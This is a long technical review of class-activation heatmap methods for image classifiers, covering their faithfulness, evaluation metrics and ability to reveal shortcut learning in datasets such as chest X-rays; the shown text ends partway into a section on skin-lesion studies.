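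Grad-CAM++ was meant to help when an object appears several times in a picture. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) argues that a plain average leaves some parts of the object too pale, and replaces it with a weighted sum in which each cell has its own multiplier. The multipliers come from a long derivation with second and third derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in this derivation and examined the multipliers it produces for 10,000 photographs with VGG-16. The values clustered around one half, but a few were as extreme as about −1.4 million and 560,000, because the formula divides by a number that can come close to zero.

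If the multipliers are nearly constant, they barely change the rescaled map. The remaining difference is that Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, and Lerma and Lucas argue that this accounts for most of its advantage over Grad-CAM in published comparisons.

Because Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients, it also no longer matches CAM on networks with global average pooling. Suppose a cell has an activation of 4 in a feature map with a weight of 1, and an activation of 10 in another with a weight of −0.5. Its value in the CAM map is 4 − 5 = −1. Grad-CAM++ drops the second feature map, so the cell gets a positive value. The extra coverage can therefore include cells that lower the class score.

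Software does not always implement the method it is named after. Lerma and Lucas found programs that use only positive gradients but call the result Grad-CAM. Others start from the probability after the softmax, although the original method uses the score before it. As the previous section explained, this brings in the competing classes and can change the map considerably. A published heatmap is hard to interpret if the paper does not specify the code.

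Smooth Grad-CAM++ adds random noise to the image several times, computes a Grad-CAM++ map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, 2025). Averaging makes the result more stable, but each map still uses one weight per feature map, so they all share the resulting error and averaging does not remove it.

### When HiResCAM is exact

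HiResCAM comes with a guarantee, under two conditions. The network must end in a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, with or without global average pooling in between, and the map must come from that last convolutional layer. Without pooling, the score in such a network is

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c$$

The gradient at each cell is its weight $w_k^c(x,y)$, so a cell's HiResCAM value is its contribution to the sum, and the values add up to the score apart from the constant. With global average pooling, the weights are equal across the grid, so CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical maps after the ReLU and rescaling. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. A hospital that uses Grad-CAM on the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 therefore gains nothing by switching to HiResCAM. At earlier layers, gradients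 generally vary across the grid, so the two methods can differ, and neither is guaranteed to show each cell's contribution to the score.

The guarantee applies to cells, and each cell can depend on a large area of the image, as the first section explained. It also applies to the score for one class, not the difference between two classes' scores.

For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and the later layers can respond differently to large ones. For example, the score might equal a tag's activation up to 2 and stay at 2 above that. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both leave the tag blank, even though covering it would reduce both the activation and the score to zero.

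*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes a version of CAM that handles this case. It gradually scales the feature maps from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the activation of 3 gives the correct contribution of 2.

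To see how much the averaging step matters in practice, Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 types of object. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because with it the two methods produce the same maps. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the cells' true contributions for every type of object. HiResCAM had an error of zero, which the proof already guaranteed.

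Draelos and Carin then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For 18 of the 20 types of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map better focused on the object than the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet variant). They suggest that Grad-CAM tends to highlight areas beyond those the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. Someone choosing between the two methods by eye would probably choose the less faithful one.

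The error can also make a sound model look flawed. In two examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for lung findings, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have suspected a shortcut that the network did not use.

### A network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested for this problem with a network that cannot use part of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its last grid had 14 × 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the next layer. The top five rows have wide receptive fields, so they still carry information from most of the image, but the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images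 correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

The test images each contain two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the blind zone. For a set called STACK-MIX, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to produce more natural pictures of one animal on top of another. Each set has 100 images. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 summary of the study, adds Opti-CAM, which searches for the best weights separately for each image. The average shares of the map in the blind zone were as follows:

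| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are ratios of norms, not shares of the total heat. Each divides the norm of the blind zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map. A uniform map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%, although only 24% of its heat is in the blind zone. Eigen-CAM scored slightly worse than a uniform map would. If the heat were spread evenly within each zone, Grad-CAM's 22.7% would mean that the blind zone was about 41% as bright as the rest of the image and held about 12% of the heat. That is a smaller error than the raw figure suggests, though the blind zone should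 have no heat at all.

In another respect, the figures understate the error. The network ignores nine rows of the last grid, but once the map is stretched to the size of the image, the blind zone covers only about the bottom three and a half of those rows. Heat on the other ignored rows does not count as an error.

HiResCAM gets a perfect result because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the connections were removed, so multiplying the activations by it also gives zero. Its guarantee does not apply here, because this network has three fully connected layers. LayerCAM, which the study did not test, should score zero for the same reason as HiResCAM.

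HiResCAM's maps can also misplace the pixels that affect the score. They can show colour only on the top five rows of the grid, which cover roughly the top 90 rows of pixels after stretching, but pixels as far down as row 170 can affect the score through the receptive fields. A shortcut in the middle of the picture could therefore influence this network and would appear in the wrong place on the map.

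Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one fully connected layer whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so the network ignores that half. All other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every cell where the image is not completely black, including cells in the ignored half. The guaranteed minimum for this expected value rises with the brightness of the image patch under the cell.

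The theorem is less striking than it sounds, because with random weights the sum at each cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average has to be positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM's formula does not force the ignored cells to zero. The trained VGG network is better evidence, because the theorem does not predict how bright those cells will be after training. The theorem also does not apply to ResNet, where global average pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same weight.

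That experiment is a deliberately hard case. Few real networks have such a sharp boundary between used and unused regions, and the second animal ensures that the feature maps are active in the blind zone. The results varied between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. They show that Grad-CAM can put substantial heat on pixels with no influence, but not how often this happens with ordinary networks and images.

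### Why Grad-CAM passed the randomisation checks

Grad-CAM's good reputation rests partly on passing a well-known test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heatmap cannot explain what a network has learned if it looks the same for a network that has learned nothing. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

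Grad-CAM's maps changed in both checks, as they should. Guided Backpropagation failed. It traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative ones on the way, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures stayed nearly the same when the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple untrained filter. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these pictures by a Grad-CAM map to add fine detail, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed that combination in 2016 and used it in many of their examples.

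Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM among the methods that passed, but one result counted against it. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, Grad-CAM scored close to the two failing methods on one of the measures of image similarity, with maps that still resembled the originals after randomisation. This may be because a coarse map stretched to full size is smooth regardless of what it shows.

The result does not conflict with the blind-zone experiment, because the checks test only whether the map depends on the weights and the labels. In the tag-and-clasp example, random weights would change the average gradient and therefore the map, so Grad-CAM would pass while still assigning half its heat to the clasp. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the first check a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Passing it therefore does not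 show that a method highlights the right places, though failing it is a good reason to reject the method.

Inception v3 ends in global average pooling and one output layer, so for this network Grad-CAM is the same as CAM and the averaging flaw cannot occur. Adebayo and colleagues also used a small network with a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, where the flaw can occur, but their checks were not designed to detect it.

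### Known answers and finer maps

A stricter test needs images for which researchers know which pixels matter. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) made such a dataset by placing circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The networks named the shape with about 99% accuracy on new images, and the background could not help them because all six classes had the same mix of backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore treat the shape's pixels as the correct answer. This is reasonable, although a network might need only one corner of a triangle to recognise it.

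They used the dataset mainly to test the scores researchers use to rank heatmap methods. One common score is Average Drop, which Oh and Noh used. It measures how much the network's confidence drops when each image is multiplied by its heatmap, and a smaller drop counts as better. But a map with the highest value everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. Of the scores in the study, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers. This casts doubt on many published comparisons, including Oh and Noh's and the original case for Grad-CAM++. A method that spreads heat widely will tend to do well on Average Drop, and Grad-CAM++ put more heat in the blind zone than Grad-CAM did.

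A better score, ROAD, removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and fills the gaps by blending in the surroundings. On a faithful map, removing the most important pixels first should reduce the confidence quickly, and removing the least important first should have little effect. ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so it cannot tell a focused map from a washed-out one with the same ranking. Domeniconi and colleagues combine it with two other measures into a new score, ARCC:

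$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image, and complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. ARCC agreed best with the known answers on the shapes dataset. On a second artificial dataset, of cartoon-like birds, it did about as well as ROAD alone. The study does not settle which method is most faithful, because it left out plain Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

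Domeniconi and colleagues also tackled the maps' low resolution. On a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each cell stands for 32 × 32 pixels, so a small marker appears as a large blob that may cover the tissue next to it. Earlier layers have finer grids, often 56 × 56, but their maps are noisy and less specific to the class. RefineCAM computes a map at several layers, stretches them to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so only regions that are bright at every layer stay bright.

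In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, this raised the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, the score fell from 0.15 to 0.07. The baseline maps come from the earliest of the chosen layers, not the usual last layer. Some of the gain may also arise because multiplying maps shrinks the highlighted area and ARCC rewards small areas.

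Sharper edges could help a researcher tell a marker from the tissue beside it. However, as Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge, multiplication cannot restore a region that the original maps missed. If a tag is bright in the map from an early layer but zero in the map from the last layer, RefineCAM removes it.

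## Which shortcuts would even a faithful heatmap fail to show?

In a network such as ResNet-50, each value in a class activation map is exactly one cell's contribution to the class score, so the map avoids the errors that can make Grad-CAM unfaithful in other networks. A shortcut can still go unnoticed, because the map shows where the evidence is but not which property counted as evidence. Many shortcuts are properties, such as colour or blur, that lie on the object itself or cover the whole image.

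### Place and property

The formula for the map, $M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$, contains the feature map values and the output weights, but not the weights of the earlier filters, which determine whether feature map $k$ responds to redness, roundness or fine texture. If one network has a feature map for red patches and another has one for round patches, and both give the same values in the same cells with the same output weight, the heatmaps are identical. Summing the feature maps also merges their contributions. A cell's value of 6 may come entirely from a lesion's shape, or 2 may come from its shape and 4 from its colour.

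An invented network with a single feature map, which measures sharpness, shows how far this can go. Its training images of skin lesions came from two clinics, and the clinic that saw most of the malignant cases had the better camera. The network adds up the four cells of the feature map and labels the image malignant if the total is above 5. One cell covers the lesion and three cover the skin around it. Two photographs of the same lesion, one sharp and one blurred, give

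$$f_{\text{sharp}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_{\text{blurred}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The totals are 8 and 3.2, so the network labels the first photograph malignant and the second benign. With an output weight of 1, these grids are also the class activation maps for "malignant". Dividing each by its maximum gives the same heatmap both times:

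$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Min–max scaling also gives two identical maps, with 1 on the lesion and 0 elsewhere. The lesion's cell is the hottest because the lesion has more fine detail than the skin. A dermatologist would see two maps centred on the lesion and no sign that the diagnosis depended on the camera.

Both maps are faithful, since their unscaled values add up to the scores. A colour scale shared by the two images would make the second map paler, but a smaller or fainter lesion could do the same. More generally, if a change in the image multiplies every value of the map by the same positive factor $s$, scaling to the maximum removes it:

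$$\frac{s\,M_c(x,y)}{\max(s\,M_c)} = \frac{M_c(x,y)}{\max(M_c)}$$

Even a faithful heatmap can fail to show a shortcut based on overall brightness. If a network's convolutional layers add no constants, halving every pixel value halves every feature map, because convolution, pooling and setting negatives to zero all preserve a common factor. The heatmap's pattern therefore stays the same. Real networks usually add constants, and real blur affects some cells more than others, so heatmaps with and without either shortcut would be similar rather than identical. Blur is a realistic enough shortcut that Adebayo and colleagues planted it in training images.

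### Colour, texture and size on the object

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. According to Rudin, this is because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. That explanation applies less to CAM, whose grid is too coarse to trace edges, but CAM maps for two classes can also match if the classes depend on different properties of the same region.

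In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied a method outside the CAM family to a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker. The method passes the score back through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. The map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour or shape mattered. Achtibat and colleagues then computed a separate map for each important filter and collected other images in which that filter contributed strongly. These suggested that colour was important, and that the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage, not anything on the head.

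Even a faithful heatmap can't distinguish a shortcut from a sign of disease when both are in the same place. If one hospital's software compresses its images more heavily, the compression alters the fine texture of the lesion as well as the background. Heat on the lesion could then come from a network that detects disease or one that detects compression. Similarly, if one hospital's stain makes tissue pinker, heat on tumour cells could reflect either the tumour or the stain.

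An object's size can also be a shortcut that a faithful heatmap fails to show. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) found that in a public dataset of lemons, close-up photographs tended to be labelled "bad quality" and distant ones "good quality". Zoom can affect the score by changing how many cells the lemon fills. If the lemon's skin contributes 2 per cell, the lemon contributes 8 when it fills four cells and 2 when it fills one, but the heatmap highlights the lemon in both cases.

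Müller and colleagues compared their method with CAM-like heatmaps, each showing one feature from a classifier's next-to-last layer. For the lemons, these maps gave a partial clue, because they highlighted brown patches for "bad quality" and the background for "good quality". For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs in which gender served as a shortcut, they highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes. These all seem sensible places to find evidence in a face, and none of the maps made the gender shortcut obvious.

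### Signals spread over the whole image

A tint, a lens distortion or a scanner's noise pattern affects every cell. Suppose a tint adds 3 to the score for "sick" in each of four cells, and a lesion adds 1 in one of them. The map's values are 4, 3, 3 and 3, and the tint accounts for 12 of the total of 13. Min–max scaling turns these values into 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the heatmap shows only the lesion. Dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which shows heat everywhere, but a viewer may attribute that to the map's low resolution.

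*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) tested a training method with a local shortcut and a diffuse one. The local shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, which the study compares to a marker on an X-ray. The diffuse shortcut was a faint pattern of random noise over the whole image, different for each class, as a stand-in for subtle distortions in a camera lens. A heatmap could reveal the line by highlighting the upper left corner, but no highlighted region would identify the noise, because the noise is present everywhere in the image.

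### Small, absent and opposing evidence

Some shortcuts have a distinct location but still don't show up separately on the map. If a pen mark 10 pixels wide lies beside a small lesion in the same 32 × 32-pixel cell, the map has one value for both. The heat there will probably look like a slightly oversized outline of the lesion.

A network may also rely on the absence of an artifact. In the hospital example, the network labels a patient healthy if there is no metal tag. The feature map that detects tags is then zero in every cell, so it adds nothing to the heatmap for any class, even though adding a tag would change the prediction. The "healthy" label may come from the constant $b_c$, which has no position. However, a trained network may have other feature maps that stay active where the artifact usually appears. In an experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM peaked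 in the marker's corner in 92% of images without the marker.

The radiologist Oakden-Rayner argues in *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability* that it is unclear what a heatmap should highlight in an X-ray without a fracture, because the reason for answering "no fracture" is that nothing in the picture looks broken.

Grad-CAM heatmaps also omit evidence against a class, because the method's ReLU removes it. Achtibat and colleagues found such evidence in a VGG-16 network that distinguishes laptops from remote controls. Filters for round buttons counted for "remote control" and against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

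Reversing the map's signs reveals some of the negative evidence that the ReLU hides, but not where positive and negative contributions cancel out in the same cell. Suppose a ruler beside a mole adds 4 to the score for "malignant" and the mole's regular border subtracts 4, both in the same cell. The cell's value is then zero, so it is blank on both maps, even though removing the ruler would lower the score by 4.

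### Cues that viewers do not recognise

A heatmap may highlight a shortcut without revealing it if the shortcut overlaps the object. In photographs labelled "safe" (the strongbox), Achtibat and colleagues found that a network responded partly to a faint watermark across the middle of the picture. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band there, which is also where the safe is. They then looked for other images in which the filter that responded to the watermark mattered, and found similar watermarks in several unrelated ImageNet classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". They suggest that the watermarks escaped quality checks because they are sometimes hard to see. The watermark helped the network recognise the safe but did not decide the prediction, since the network still recognised the safe when they switched off the 20 filters that responded most to the writing.

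Even experts cannot recognise some cues. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that neural networks can classify a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible. If sex correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, a network can use it as a shortcut, and a clinician cannot recognise that shortcut from a heatmap that highlights brain tissue.

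Viewers have trouble even when they know which artifact to look for. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked non-experts whether the border had influenced the prediction. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps detected the influence in 75% of cases where it existed, but correctly ruled it out in only 53% of cases where it did not. Guessing would give 50% for both. With the method that adds example images for each filter, the figures were 89% and 73%. Participants who saw integrated gradients, a pixel-level method, did worst and reported the highest confidence.

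In an earlier experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used saliency maps from outside the CAM family to judge whether a network relied more on the picture or on a caption written into it. They were right 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. The caption was easy to see and occupied its own part of the image, but the maps did not help people judge how much it mattered.

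### Training networks to ignore the background

If a network performed poorly on new data only because it relied on cues outside the relevant region, training it to ignore everything outside that region should both shift the heat into the region and improve the predictions. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this with ResNet-18 networks in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Their heatmaps were input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion maps, none of which are CAM methods.

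The first experiment used artificial images of one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box always appeared in the bottom right corner if there were two crosses and in the bottom left if there was one. The test images reversed this rule. An ordinary network learned the position of the box and ranked the test images the wrong way round. Methods that used masks around the crosses prevented this to varying degrees, and networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the masks generally made better predictions. The clearest exception was a network trained only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. It classified the test images well, although its heatmaps still marked the box as important.

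Viviano and colleagues then built two X-ray datasets that were arguably more realistic. In the first, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from the PadChest collection and 10% from one published by the US National Institutes of Health, and the test set reversed these proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differed visibly. In the second dataset, the task was to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. The masks were boxes around the affected areas.

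The experiment compared ordinary training with five alternatives. One shuffled the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's internal values for the full image and for the shuffled version. An adversarial method also discouraged these differences, using a second network that tried to tell the two versions apart. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalised gradients outside the mask. The table gives average results over ten training runs. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the hottest part of the input-gradient map, divided by the total area they cover.

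| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Without the shortcut in the data, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart images and 0.76 on the pneumonia images, so the shortcuts lowered AUC considerably. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff recovered most of the lost AUC, although the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but performed at chance, so choosing the pneumonia network by overlap would have meant rejecting three that predicted better. On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved the overlap a great deal, but their gains in AUC were smaller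 than the variation between training runs.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. The pneumonia data support this, because the direction of the X-rays changed the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so a box around the diseased lung contains part of the shortcut. But the heatmaps may instead have been unfaithful, or a filter that learned a pattern inside the mask may have responded to the same pattern outside it. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and caution that their datasets were small and their shifts large. The study is good evidence that overlap between heatmap and mask was a poor guide to generalisation in these data, but it is weaker evidence about the reason.

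### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

The largest comparison of this type for chest X-rays uses radiologists' outlines as the standard. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, on ten findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three others outlined them independently, which gave a human benchmark for the heatmaps. The study scored the heatmaps and the benchmark radiologists by their overlap with the reference outlines and by hit rate, which is the share of cases where the hottest pixel, or the single point chosen by a radiologist, fell inside the reference outline.

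Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its average overlap was 24% below the human benchmark and its average hit rate was 29% below. The overlap gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. The maps were worst for findings that were small or had long or irregular shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect this is partly because the software stretches a grid of about 14 × 14 cells to an image of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. For two findings, Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists but not a better hit rate.

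The result for support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes, is particularly relevant to shortcuts because chest drains have served as shortcuts in other X-ray classifiers. The network detected these devices with an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest pixel fell on a device in only 36% of cases. The network may have relied on something else, such as the typical posture of a bedridden patient. But if it used the devices themselves, Grad-CAM often misplaced its peak for the type of object that a researcher checking for shortcuts would look for.

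Saporta and colleagues point out that poor overlap may be due to the network, the map or both. Good overlap is ambiguous too. In the sharpness example, the heatmap would overlap with any outline of the lesion, even though the network responds to the camera. The radiologists drew their outlines without reference to the network, so they contain no information about what it used.

A heatmap can also agree with the outline of an abnormality because of anatomy. The heart is in nearly the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a map that always highlighted that area would overlap well with outlines of an enlarged heart. Choe and colleagues' central blob similarly located half the objects in ImageNet. Saporta and colleagues list the effect of such consistent locations as a question for future work.

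They also found that overlap increased with the network's confidence, and suggested that heatmaps may be safer to use when a positive prediction is confident. The correlation was modest (0.29 across all findings) and partly an artifact of the analysis, which blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was low. Confidence is also a poor safeguard against shortcuts, because a network that relies on a hospital's metal tag will be most confident when the tag is clearly visible.

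### What more classes and more images can recover

Many of these examples concern one map of one image, but researchers can compute more. Rudin criticises showing only the map for the correct class, since near-identical maps for "husky" and "flute" would reveal that the map does not explain the choice. Maps for several classes, or the difference between two, can also reveal evidence that lowers a rival class's score. Extra maps do not help with the sharpness example, where the only other class is "benign" and its map is the same grid with the sign reversed.

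Looking at many images helps reveal artifacts that are absent from some of them and patterns too weak to notice in a single image. This is laborious, and *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), a study of skin-lesion classifiers, predicts that visual inspection will become impractical for large test sets. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes one solution, which is to group similar heatmaps automatically and show the groups to a person. A cluster of maps with heat in the same corner is much easier to spot than one such map among thousands.

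Achara and colleagues replace visual inspection with a statistical comparison of three networks. The first, the network under test, may have learned a shortcut related to sex. The second learns the same diagnosis from data in which sex and diagnosis are balanced, and the third learns to predict sex. The method divides every Grad-CAM map into regions, ranks the regions by average heat, and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. It then removes from the other two networks' rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the tested network differs from the balanced one by ranking the regions that predict sex higher.

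The method was tested on chest X-rays in which almost all patients with fluid around the lungs were women and almost all the others were men. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the images were divided into regions. The correlation fell towards zero as more women without fluid and men with it were added to the training data. The method can therefore detect a shortcut that no viewer would recognise on a single map. However, someone must already suspect the shortcut, because the method requires labelling the images by sex and training a network to predict it. The images also have to line up, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each.

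Even at this scale, two networks can rank the same regions highly but use different properties of them, so the correlation supports the suspicion of a shortcut without proving it. Achara and colleagues suggest that the sex signal in the X-rays comes partly from the shadow of breast tissue, but they warn that this is a human explanation and may not describe what the network uses.

Other methods try to identify the property by adding examples to the map. *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) both criticize heatmaps for showing where a network finds something but not what it finds, and both extract recurring patterns from the network's internal values. The second does this for up to 60 images at once. A person still has to work out what the examples have in common. For the sharpness network, the strongest examples would all be sharp photographs of lesions,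 and a dermatologist might well describe what they share as "lesions" rather than sharpness.

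## When have heatmaps exposed a shortcut in a real dataset?

Researchers have used heatmaps to find shortcuts in chest X-rays, skin images, heart scans and everyday photographs. The strongest cases combine the heatmap with a second test, such as removing the highlighted region. The most famous example, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, was discovered using a method outside the CAM family.

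### Metal tokens in chest X-rays

The invented hospital tag from the first section has a real counterpart. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others. One likely reason is that most Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

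A DenseNet-121 trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because the set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but its confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) lies entirely below 0.931.

The same network had an AUC of only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each set was tested alone. The combined AUC can exceed both because AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients. In about three quarters of the combined pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right without using the lungs, and gets half credit for pairs from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues found that this rule has an AUC of 0.861.

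To see how a network could tell the hospitals apart, they trained another one to predict the source of each image. It correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They then computed class activation maps for 100 NIH images and used softmax to turn the three hospitals' values in each cell into probabilities. On average, 36 of the 49 cells gave NIH a probability of at least 95%, and the corners contributed especially strongly.

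For individual images, Zech and colleagues subtracted the maps for the other two hospitals from the NIH map, and then subtracted the average value. They did this because so many cells supported a prediction of NIH that the most influential ones would not otherwise have stood out. The resulting map highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

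Zech and colleagues conclude that the network did not need the token, since most regions contained signs of the hospital, perhaps from image processing or compression. This is plausible, but a cell over the lungs has a wide receptive field and can also carry information from the corner, so some of the 36 cells may have responded to the token. Covering the tokens and retesting the network would have helped settle this, but the study reports no such test.

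These maps come from the network that predicted the hospital, although Draelos and Carin describe them as revealing what a pneumonia network used. The maps show only that a pneumonia network could have recognised the hospital. The evidence that it did comes from a separate experiment, in which Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but different rates at the two hospitals.

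| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates were unequal, it did better on internal tests and worse on external ones. This is strong evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited the difference between hospitals, but it does not show how much the tokens contributed.

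### Dark corners and rulers in skin images

The skin-lesion study *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* found a suspicious cue but did not test the effect of removing it. The researchers trained 30 versions of the Inception network to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in HAM10000, a public collection of skin images taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. The average AUC was 0.85. They examined a random selection with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions.

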